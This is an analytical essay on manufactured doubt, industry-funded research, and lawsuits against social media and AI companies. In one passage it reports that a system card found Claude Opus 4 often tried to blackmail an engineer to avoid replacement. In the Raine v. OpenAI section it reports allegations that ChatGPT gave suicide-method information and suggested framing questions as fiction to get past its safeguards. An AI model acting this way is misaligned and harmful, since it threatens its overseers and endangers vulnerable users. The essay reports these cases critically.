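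A study's design can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. Researchers at Twitter, now X, tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of false posts. They measured sharing only after a note appeared, when most of the sharing was over. If 80% of shares come before the note and the note halves the rest, the study would report a 50% reduction, but the post's total spread would fall by only 10%.

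Standards of proof can vary within one company's research too. In a joint study of the 2020 election by Meta and academics, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.5% of the time. Because the researchers were testing many outcomes, they adjusted the 1.5% to 7.6%, which was above the usual 5% limit, and treated the result as not significant. An earlier Meta paper on the platform's benefits to well-being had used a 10% limit. Adjusting for many tests is good practice, but Meta's researchers had applied a looser standard to findings that favored the company.

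Companies also choose whom to fund. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges" that discourage users from sharing false posts. This work is useful, but it directs attention to users' behaviour and away from the design of the platform. The 2026 study of 295 papers found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies changed these researchers' interests or selected people who already had them, as drug companies had selected heart researchers.

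Obstruction of research is easier to see. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many outside researchers relied on. X told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

A company can also cooperate selectively. Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about its teenage users through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. The laboratories are not allowed to ask what content the teenagers saw, so they could work honestly and publish all their results without being able to detect harm from, say, posts that encourage eating disorders.

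Much less has been documented about AI than about tobacco. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an article that compares AI research with tobacco research, cites reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a public test and released a different one. If the reports are right, Meta exaggerated its model's abilities, which is different from hiding a danger. The best AI cases come from inside the companies.

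### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

In 2020 Google began requiring its scientists to consult lawyers, policy staff and publicists before studying certain "sensitive topics", including bias in Google's own services. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report based on internal messages and interviews, says that Google asked authors in at least three cases not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what YouTube users see next, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean they should "hide from the real challenges".

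Abdalla and Abdalla quote the words about tone without the qualification and present them as an instruction to Google's scientists in general. But the changes to the paper are more troubling than the message. A draft raised the concern that such systems could spread disinformation and lead to political polarisation. The published version said they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the authors had removed every reference to Google's products.

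Google handled another paper less severely. Its researchers had found that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the authors removed a discussion of the legal risks, and Google published the finding. Google's lawyers may have wanted to avoid giving an argument to people who might sue.

The best-known dispute concerned Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team and left in December 2020. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on how language models could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google says it accepted her resignation, and a senior executive complained that the paper ignored efforts to reduce the harms it described. Bak-Coleman and colleagues state that Google fired her for refusing to retract published work, which matches neither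 account.

At OpenAI, the dispute has been about research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relies on reporting by WIRED. At least one other member of the team also left. Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic damage such as lost jobs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, a former political adviser known for damage control.

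OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading developer it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes" of AI. That could mean that OpenAI should solve the problems it finds, or that it should publish a problem only when it has a solution. Under the second reading, OpenAI would delay bad news without falsifying it.

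Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a study that OpenAI withheld, so outsiders cannot check the accusation as they could check DuPont's files on C8. Earlier incidents make the accusation more plausible. Fortune (2024) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had criticised a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly faulted the company. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him and left in October 2024. He attributed the difficulty to OpenAI's high profile and the many angles from which people reviewed its work. A company that restricts its researchers out of caution, with no plan to mislead the public, may still keep important findings from being published.

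### Findings that hurt the company that publishes them

AI developers also publish evidence that their products are dangerous, whereas DuPont kept comparable findings about C8 in its files for decades. A system card is a report that a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. In the card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported that the model often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario in which it was about to be replaced. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic has also reported the use of its models for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns.

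These disclosures are the best evidence against treating AI companies as a new tobacco industry. Hiscott's cynical explanation is that leaders who stress the dangers make themselves look like the only people able to manage them. A report of alarming abilities can also serve as an advertisement, since a model that can plan blackmail can presumably plan other tasks. But a company that only wanted to advertise could describe the abilities without the misconduct.

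Strauss and colleagues argue that companies' disclosures concentrate on malicious use and ignore ordinary commercial uses that may do as much harm. The disputes at Google and OpenAI fit this pattern, because they concerned what recommendation systems do to users and what AI does to employment. A company can blame criminals for malware, but it has nobody else to blame for harm its product does when used as intended. Its openness about malicious use is therefore weak evidence that it is open about the harms of ordinary use. Exxon's scientists, similarly, published accurate research while the company's advertisements cast doubt on it.

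Disclosures the companies made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 are better evidence that they are willing to share bad news than the disclosures the law now requires.

### Dependence without bad faith

Even if every AI company were completely honest, outside researchers would still depend on them for evidence. The companies hold the records of what users ask and how models respond, along with reports of failures and the results of internal tests. Without those records, an outsider can find examples of harm but cannot work out how often it happens. A researcher who collects 200 cases of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot cannot calculate the rate without the total number of medical conversations, which only the company knows. The rate would be one in 500 if there were 100,000 conversations and one in 5,000 if there were a million.

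Companies can release some of this information without revealing private conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study Claude use while protecting users' privacy. But Strauss and colleagues point out that it covered only people who used Anthropic's own app, not businesses that had built Claude into their products. They want outside researchers to have regular access to such data, with legal protection for companies that provide it.

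Academics can also come to depend on companies for computing power. Many cannot afford to run large models, so companies offer them credits for their cloud services. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging such credits were less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers who received hardware or time on shared supercomputers were more likely to use open models and to build on them. These are correlations, and the scientists who applied for credits may have already wanted to use a closed model.

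Nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can inspect it or keep a copy, so if the company changes or withdraws the model, other researchers cannot repeat experiments that used it. Among papers from poorer countries that engaged with AI models, the share relying only on models available through a company's online service rose from 0.4% to 10%. A scientist in one of these countries who found a serious fault in such a model could become unable to demonstrate it, even if the company withdrew the model for ordinary business reasons.

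Some of the people who study this dependence share it. Trišović and Sivaloganathan used OpenAI's models to sort their papers and identify the funders. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to decide which papers were about safety. Two of the researchers who measured company ties in social media research disclosed that their centre had received money and cloud credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies they were studying. These examples show how hard it would be to restrict the field to people with no company ties, though they don't make the findings suspect.

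### The critics' funders

Research that warns about AI also has sponsors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks, mostly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Such a foundation does not lose sales when a government regulates AI, but like a company, it can bias a field through its choice of grantees.

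Critics of the industry can also have commercial backers. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without mentioning its funding. Their source was the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit that had received funding from Oracle, a Google competitor. Google used that connection to cast doubt on the group's work, and Abdalla and Abdalla noted the irony of a company objecting to research because of who funded it. Any study that sorts papers on AI's harms by funder should therefore treat foundations and competitors the same way as the companies being criticized.

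### From a funded paper to a delayed rule

To show that company money delayed an AI rule, a historian would need evidence of a research conclusion that the money changed, an official who relied on that conclusion, and a rule that would otherwise have passed sooner. No AI case has all three. Historians could attempt to show this for tobacco because they had internal documents, but even there the length of the delay is uncertain.

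Some of the conditions for manufactured doubt are present in AI research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media papers with company ties received roughly twice as much attention as others, including more references in policy documents. The companies' better data may explain the difference, and a reference does not show that a paper changed anyone's decision. The closest AI case is the 2024 policy paper with the unlisted company affiliations, but no one has shown that it slowed regulation.

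## Social media and chatbot lawsuits: disputing causation in court

A company sued over an injury has to set out its doubts about the evidence in court, where the other side can answer them. The person suing must prove that the product did harm and that the company was at fault. In 2026 American juries heard such claims about social media for the first time, while families of people who had died by suicide were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT.

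### The first verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and claimed that autoplay, notifications and endless feeds had hooked her and worsened her mental health. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the jurors had to ignore the posts and videos she saw, because a 1996 law shields platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Her lawyers therefore had to base their case on the platforms' design.

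They had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her troubles. California's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. The design did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one.

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a kind of injury, from specific causation, whether it injured a particular person. Most of the reported defence concerned K.G.M. herself. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that she had hardly been exposed, since she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. Both were fair points to put to a jury, but a troubled home does not rule out a second cause, and her therapists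 may not have looked for one.

The companies also disputed general causation. Kayser-Bril (2026) reports in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that experts from Meta and YouTube called the evidence too weak to blame their products. Kayser-Bril, a critic of the industry, compares this argument to the tobacco companies' calls for more research, but does not name the experts or the studies they relied on. According to Eleftheros Typos' *«Δεν παραπλάνησα το Κογκρέσο»*, a Greek newspaper report that draws on Reuters, Meta has often cited a National Academies finding that research does not show social media changing children's mental health. The Academies' 2023 report did reach roughly that conclusion about the population as a whole, but it did not conclude that no child is harmed.

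The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours and awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Both companies appealed in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Meta says teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Teen mental health is profoundly complex, but that does not rule out a link to a single app.

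### Settlements that left the question open

States had an easier case. New Mexico sued under consumer protection law, so it did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. A jury there imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta a day before the Los Angeles verdict. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) puts the eventual total at $942 million.

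In August, several days into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with most of the other states. Reports of the deal's size vary. *Elder Fraud Risk And Pleading Lessons From Meta Cases* (Gilfix and Gicqueau, 2026) gives a maximum of $16.68 billion for 29 states, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (PBS News, 2026) gives $17 billion for 47 states, and The Straits Times gives more than $18 billion for 52 attorneys general. The different counts of states may explain much of the gap. Meta can withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube make similar agreements, according to *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* (Morris).

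The next individual test cases produced no verdict against Meta either. One plaintiff withdrew her claims against Meta after settling with the other companies. Two more settled with Meta around the start of their trial in October, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant expected to face the jury, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The first school district chosen for trial settled with every company.

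A settlement prevents a jury from deciding causation, and it does not show that the plaintiff was right, because a company may settle to avoid legal fees, bad publicity or the risk of losing. Morris, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that Meta paid the two teenagers a total of $7 million and that about 9,800 cases were pending against the four largest companies, about 2,000 of them from school districts. Settling the other 7,800 at $3.5 million each would cost about $27 billion. That is probably far too high, since lawyers may have put forward stronger cases first and Meta would not pay for all of them. But even a fraction of that would make disputing the evidence less profitable.

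### What an average says about one teenager

Meta helped with the best published experiment on the subject. Before the 2020 election, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts. According to the journalism website Nieman Lab (2024), one group received $150 to leave Facebook for six weeks, while the comparison group received $25 to leave for the first week. Meta switched off the accounts itself, so participants could not easily cheat.

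Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram*, report that six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) interpreted the study as showing little evidence of harm.

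Suppose 10% of users score badly enough on the index to count as depressed. If leaving the platform improved everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations, that share would fall to about 9%. Only about one in ten depressed users would then be depressed because of the platform, so a plaintiff with no other evidence would lose.

But the same average could come from large effects on a few people. If 19 users in 20 felt no difference and the twentieth improved by 1.2 standard deviations, the average would still be 0.06. In that small group, leaving the platform would cut the share with depression from 10% to less than 1%, so more than nine in ten of its depressed members would be ill because of the platform. A jury has to decide whether the plaintiff belongs to such a group, and the average doesn't show this. K.G.M. also claimed that the platforms had worsened problems she might have had anyway,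 which was easier to prove than that they had made her ill.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about children. Its participants were adults. Jurors could consider the effect of endless scrolling but not the effect of the posts, and the experiment cannot separate the two because people who leave a platform lose both its content and its design. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram later relied much more on algorithmic recommendations, so even a good experiment from 2020 describes an older product.

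Eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that the company claimed no power to restrict the findings but was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods.

### Project Mercury

Also in 2020, Meta ran a smaller project with the survey firm Nielsen, called Project Mercury. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, describes it from a filing by lawyers for American school districts. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

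The plaintiffs allege that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the result, and that it internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. According to the filing, a staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another employee worried that staying silent would resemble tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared.

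Meta's objection to the method has some merit. People who have read that Facebook makes users miserable may expect to feel better without it, and so report that they do. Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have left Facebook. As the economist Matthew Gentzkow told Nieman Lab, "we don't have a sugar pill for Facebook". But the larger 2020 experiment, which Gentzkow helped to lead, had the same weakness, and Meta took part in it anyway. The results of that experiment pointed in the same direction as Mercury's. Meta therefore had reason to treat Mercury's result cautiously, but the flaw was a poor reason to keep it from outsiders who could have judged it for themselves.

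Meta's part in the larger study also suggests that the company did not suppress every unwelcome finding. The researchers circulated their results in April 2025, seven months before the allegations about Mercury became public. By contrast, the EPA accused DuPont of failing to report what it knew about C8.

The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, despite its Mercury study. That answer may have been literally accurate, because a week-long study of Facebook users in general would not measure harm to teenage girls. But it would still have left out something the legislators plainly wanted to know.

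Sattizahn (2025), another former Meta researcher, told the Senate in written answers that company lawyers reviewed research on "sensitive" subjects, including harm to children, at every stage. He said they often told him that a study could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. If he is right, Meta sometimes prevented research rather than withholding its results. Lawsuits can encourage this, since a company that never studies a danger has fewer damaging documents to hand over.

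Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set an undefined standard of proof of his own. In a deposition shown to the New Mexico jury, he said he had lifted a temporary ban on Instagram filters that imitated plastic surgery because the examples people gave him were not convincing as "clear evidence" of harm, according to WSOC-TV's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*. He also said he cared about letting people express themselves, which is a legitimate concern. But anecdotes were likely to be the only evidence available until the company tested the filters.

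Some of the internal messages are weaker evidence than they look. One employee allegedly called Instagram a drug, and another replied, "We're basically pushers." *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms* reports that an employee later testified that the remarks were sarcastic. *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports a former engineer's testimony that Meta put user numbers ahead of children's safety. This testimony supports a claim of negligence but does not show that the product made anyone ill.

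### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They say he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about wanting to die. They allege that it gave him information about methods, offered to help write a suicide note and discouraged him from talking to his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. In an amended complaint, they accused the company of relaxing its rules on such conversations to keep users engaged.

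OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It said that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that he had looked for information elsewhere, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also blamed misuse, saying he had used the service as a minor without his parents' consent and had evaded its safeguards.

His earlier suicidal thoughts bear on what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they do not settle the question, since encouragement may be most dangerous to someone already at risk. The 100 warnings show that a safeguard worked some of the time, and a jury would need to read them alongside the replies his parents complain about. The misuse argument is mainly about who is responsible. A company may still be liable for a forbidden use it could foresee, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore an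 age rule. The parents also say that ChatGPT itself suggested one way round the safeguards, which was to present the questions as research for fiction.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a statement acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The statement makes the parents' account of how the product failed more plausible, but it does not prove that the failure caused the death.

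No jury appears to have decided the Raine case by late 2026, and other claims have multiplied. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents say he had no history of mental illness. If so, OpenAI could not use the argument about earlier illness that it made against the Raines. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a claim by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

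Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025. His estate alleges that neither death would have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, which had allegedly confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. He had also been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside one by his mother's estate. The judge did not rule on what caused either death but reasoned, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's.

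### Why one death is hard to attribute

Suicide usually has several causes, and they can depend on each other. If 100 deaths each required both severe depression and a chatbot's encouragement, treating the depression would have prevented all 100, and so would removing the encouragement. Both factors caused every death, so proving that a person was already ill does not rule out the chatbot as a cause. But the records would look much the same if the person would have died without the chatbot's encouragement.

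Some suicides are also certain to follow chatbot conversations by coincidence. In late 2025 OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. If users died at that rate, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide every week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have discussed suicide with the chatbot beforehand, since OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A transcript gives a jury much better evidence than it would have about most influences on a person's life, but it cannot show what that person would have done after a different reply.

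American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions. The families therefore face a legal obstacle as well as a scientific one.

Researchers could answer the general question if companies gave them the data. Suicide is about as rare as lung cancer was in the second-hand smoke example, so detecting a 30% increase in a one-year study would again take about two million people in each group. Linking ChatGPT's records to death records could provide groups that large, but people in distress may use chatbots more, so heavy users could have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot did no harm. Researchers could reduce that problem by comparing people who had all told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but then received different kinds of replies.

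An experiment would remove more of the doubt about causation. Assigning people to a more dangerous chatbot would be unethical, but a company planning to introduce a stronger safeguard could give it to a random half of users first. If the safeguard cut the share of users in a suicidal crisis from 0.15% to 0.12% a week, about 235,000 people in each group would be enough to detect the drop. The company would need a better measure than users' messages, because a safeguard that only led people to hide their feelings would also appear to work. Social media companies could test autoplay or endless feeds the same way, which would answer the design question that the K.G.M. jury had to decide without such a test.

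Even a perfect experiment would leave specific causation open. It would show how many deaths a safeguard prevented, but not which ones.

### Contesting, withholding and paying

Every company here has contested its liability, which is a defendant's right and no evidence of deceit. Withholding results is a more serious charge, and paying others to mislead the public is more serious still. The public evidence for the last two varies a great deal:

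| Company | Withholding results | Paying to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Detailed allegations that quote internal documents; Meta says the study was flawed | Alleged in general terms |
| YouTube and Snap | Alleged in less detail | Alleged in general terms |
| TikTok | Alleged in less detail | A specific allegation about one sponsorship |
| OpenAI | No withheld study of suicide is known | No evidence |

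The school districts' lawyers allege that the social media platforms tried to pay child-focused organisations to defend their products in public. Their clearest example is TikTok's sponsorship of the National PTA, which represents American parent-teacher associations. TikTok staff allegedly boasted that the PTA would "do whatever we want" and that its chief executive would make press statements for them. If that is accurate, TikTok bought influence over an organisation that parents trusted. To show that TikTok paid to mislead parents, the plaintiffs would also need to identify a false or misleading statement that resulted from the sponsorship, and Insurance Journal's account of the filing includes none.

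The comparison between Meta and the tobacco companies is therefore strongest on withholding research, and even there it rests on one study with real weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed both the fault in long conversations and the number of users at risk, although it chose what to count and outsiders could not check the figures. A jury could accept the Raines' central claim, that OpenAI knowingly made its product less safe, without finding that the company had hidden or distorted any research.

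## Telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt

Honest doubters and paid ones often use the same words, so any test has to look at what they do. Goldberg and Vandenberg built such a test from five campaigns. They first listed every deceptive action they found in the tobacco industry's papers and in books and journalism about the industry. They then did the same for the coal industry, the sugar industry, the weedkiller maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute with its associated scientists, adding new tactics to the list.

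They ended with 28 tactics, five of which appeared in every campaign:

- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting reputable supporters
- misrepresenting data
- using exaggerated or absolute language
- influencing government and the law

Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that these five together give "the strongest indication" that an industry's doubt is manufactured. They suggest using the list to examine newer industries such as e-cigarettes and fracking. They do not want the list applied mechanically, since they give more weight to hiding results than to hosting a one-sided conference. They also distinguish people who manufacture doubt from those who pass it on, sometimes without knowing it is false.

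### A test without a control group

Goldberg and Vandenberg chose the five campaigns because they were well documented and had done great damage. Their list of tactics therefore shows what known deceivers do, but not how often honest campaigners do the same. A blood test tried only on sick people has the same fault, because nobody knows how many healthy people would also test positive. The list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture that Birhane and colleagues applied to AI has this problem too.

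Every lobby recruits reputable supporters, including those that want more regulation. Groups that warn about AI seek signatures from eminent scientists, and Public First spent heavily to influence who would write the laws. Some of the tactics have narrower definitions than their labels suggest. "Attack study design", for example, covers only complaints about flaws that barely affect a result. But to count that tactic, a reader first has to decide whether the flaw mattered, which is often what the two sides disagree about.

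Invented numbers show how little a common tactic proves. Suppose every deceptive campaign uses a certain tactic and 80% of honest ones do too. Finding it multiplies the odds of deceit by

1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

Finding five such tactics multiplies the odds of deception by 1.25⁵, or about 3, if the tactics are independent. If 10 campaigns in 100 are deceptive, all 10 will use all five tactics, but so will about 30 of the 90 honest ones. Three-quarters of the campaigns that fit the profile would be honest. That share could be higher, because a company that hires a public relations firm may acquire several tactics at once. If the same 80% of honest campaigns used all five, finding all five would multiply the odds by only 1.25.

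Five campaigns are also too few to show that all deceptive campaigns use a tactic. Even if the five were a random sample, finding a tactic in all of them would be consistent with only 55% of deceptive campaigns using it. The sample also includes no campaigns that failed, so it doesn't support Goldberg and Vandenberg's claim that the common tactics are the most effective.

Researchers could measure the false-positive rate, meaning the share of honest campaigns that fit the profile, by asking people to look for the tactics in a mix of deceptive campaigns and honest ones without knowing the outcomes. If none of 59 honest campaigns fitted the profile, the rate would probably be below 5%. Establishing that 59 campaigns were honest would be the hard part, because it would take the same internal documents as proving deceit.

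At least one campaign for regulation nearly fits the profile. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Siegel (2007) accused anti-smoking groups of exaggerating. He supported smoking bans and had testified for them in more than 50 cities. One group, Action on Smoking and Health, claimed that 30 minutes of secondhand smoke could raise a non-smoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to that of a smoker. It cited an experiment that found a change in how the lining of blood vessels worked, but no change in blood flow to the heart at rest. The group repeated the claim to every member of New Hampshire's House of Representatives, and a doctor on a state tobacco board reportedly told the press much the same. When Siegel objected, other campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money and removed him from an email list.

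If Siegel is right, the movement used four of the five common tactics and also attacked a critic personally. It was still correct that years of exposure cause heart disease. The list can be used to identify bad conduct, but it's a poor guide to which side is right about the product.

### Signs that honest campaigns seldom show

A sign of deceit is useful if honest campaigns rarely show it, even if some deceptive campaigns don't show it either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that investigators with full access to a company's files would find private statements contradicting its public ones in 60% of deceptive campaigns and 2% of honest ones. Finding such statements would multiply the odds of deceit by 30, raising the probability of deceit from 10% to about 77%.

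Such contradictions are good evidence only if both statements concern the same claim at about the same time. Metabolife's letter about ephedra may not meet the timing condition. The private statement must also come from someone whose view the company had reason to trust. If one researcher in a hundred wrongly believes that a product is dangerous, a company with 2,000 researchers will have 20 who believe it, and their emails will look like proof of a cover-up. The cigarette evidence is much stronger because the visiting British scientists found that almost everyone they met in the American industry accepted the link with cancer.

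A company that suppresses a result will usually say the study was flawed, and sometimes it was. Outsiders can check whether the company accepted other studies with the same flaw, as Meta did in the case of Project Mercury.

Hidden sponsorship suggests the company expected readers to discount the work if they knew who had paid for it. But a missing disclosure is weak evidence by itself, because the author may have been careless or read the rules narrowly. Creating a front group takes planning, so it is harder to explain as an oversight.

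Outsiders can more easily spot a standard of proof that no feasible study could meet, because checking it takes only arithmetic. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (de Camargo, 2026) includes "impossible expectations", such as a demand for complete certainty, among 11 tactics of science denial. Philip Morris's relative-risk threshold was impossible to meet for second-hand smoke, whereas the benzene regulator could have met its critics' demand with existing data. Advocates of regulation can also set impossible standards, as de M. Touart did when he demanded conclusive proof that leaded petrol was not poisonous. An impossible standard is a bad basis for a rule even if the person proposing it is sincere.

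Readers can also compare a study's design with its conclusion. *Identifying agnotological ploys* (2018) recommends this method because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. (Agnotology is the study of how people create and maintain ignorance.) *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller 2021) gives the example of corn engineered to poison rootworms. In an industry researcher's first experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate the corn had died after eight days. In his next, he stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybirds. The second experiment could support a claim about seven days but not a general claim of safety. Anyone who read both experiments could see this without knowing why he had stopped.

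### Can dissent be bad for science?

Some philosophers of science want to judge dissent without investigating motives at all. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, discuss a think tank, the American Enterprise Institute, that offered scientists $10,000 for results contradicting an IPCC report. The offer looks like an attempt to buy conclusions. But scientists often hope for a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can lead to good research. Some climate sceptics are also sincere. Biddle and Leuschner therefore propose four conditions that, if all are met, make dissent harmful to knowledge:

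- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- It avoids false alarms, which hurt producers, at the cost of missing dangers, which hurt the public.
- The two kinds of error fall largely on different people.

Biddle and Leuschner's example is the dispute over Michael Mann's "hockey stick" graph, which showed temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century. Two critics without climate training published attacks on it that Biddle and Leuschner consider deeply flawed. In 2005 a congressman, Joe Barton, used the controversy to demand Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to seek legal advice and answer the demands when he could have been doing research. Biddle and Leuschner fear that such attacks also make other scientists understate their findings. Their evidence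 for this is thinner. It relies partly on a few scientists' remarks, and ordinary scientific caution could have the same effect.

An equally bad paper attacking Einstein's theory of relativity would do little damage, because no powerful group would have a reason to promote it. The effects of dissent therefore matter in this account, but harmful effects alone are not enough to condemn dissent. GAO's criticism of the ephedra data shows how much depends on the second condition, because only the quality of GAO's work clears it. If ephedra was dangerous, dismissing the evidence could have led to deaths. Demanding more evidence protected the makers from a false alarm, while their customers bore the risk of a missed danger.

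Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think that any such test will also catch dissent that science needs. Their earlier paper, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, called targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) argues that the usual criteria are flawed and that the usual remedies could make matters worse. Miller sets out their objections to the four conditions. People who denied that HIV causes AIDS did great harm, but their claims threatened drug companies' profits, so the third condition does not fit. Scientists also disagree about whether someone has broken a standard. For example, Mann's critics discarded a pattern in the data as noise, while his defenders said the pattern was the warming itself.

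A test based on money would be no better, because people on the mainstream side can have financial stakes too. Furman, reviewing de Melo-Martín and Intemann's *The Fight against Doubt*, repeats the book's examples of Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccines who had investments in the vaccine industry, and a former head of the IPCC who had investments in alternative energy. De Melo-Martín and Intemann put more hope in public trust. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream researchers of racism, so he turned to scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and 330,000 people died avoidably as a result.

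The first objection makes Biddle and Leuschner's test less useful but does not refute it, because they offered their conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Miller would replace the test with three requirements: a politically legitimate process, a fair distribution of risk and a workable standard of evidence. Only the third is mainly a scientific question, so people with different politics would still reach different verdicts. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* traces the damage to skewed research and effective publicity for it.

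Suppressing bad dissent has drawbacks as well. *Does it harm science to suppress dissenting evidence* reports a computer model in which scientists usually learned less when contrary results went unpublished, even if someone was deliberately producing biased ones. But they agreed on the correct answer sooner, which could matter in an emergency such as a pandemic.

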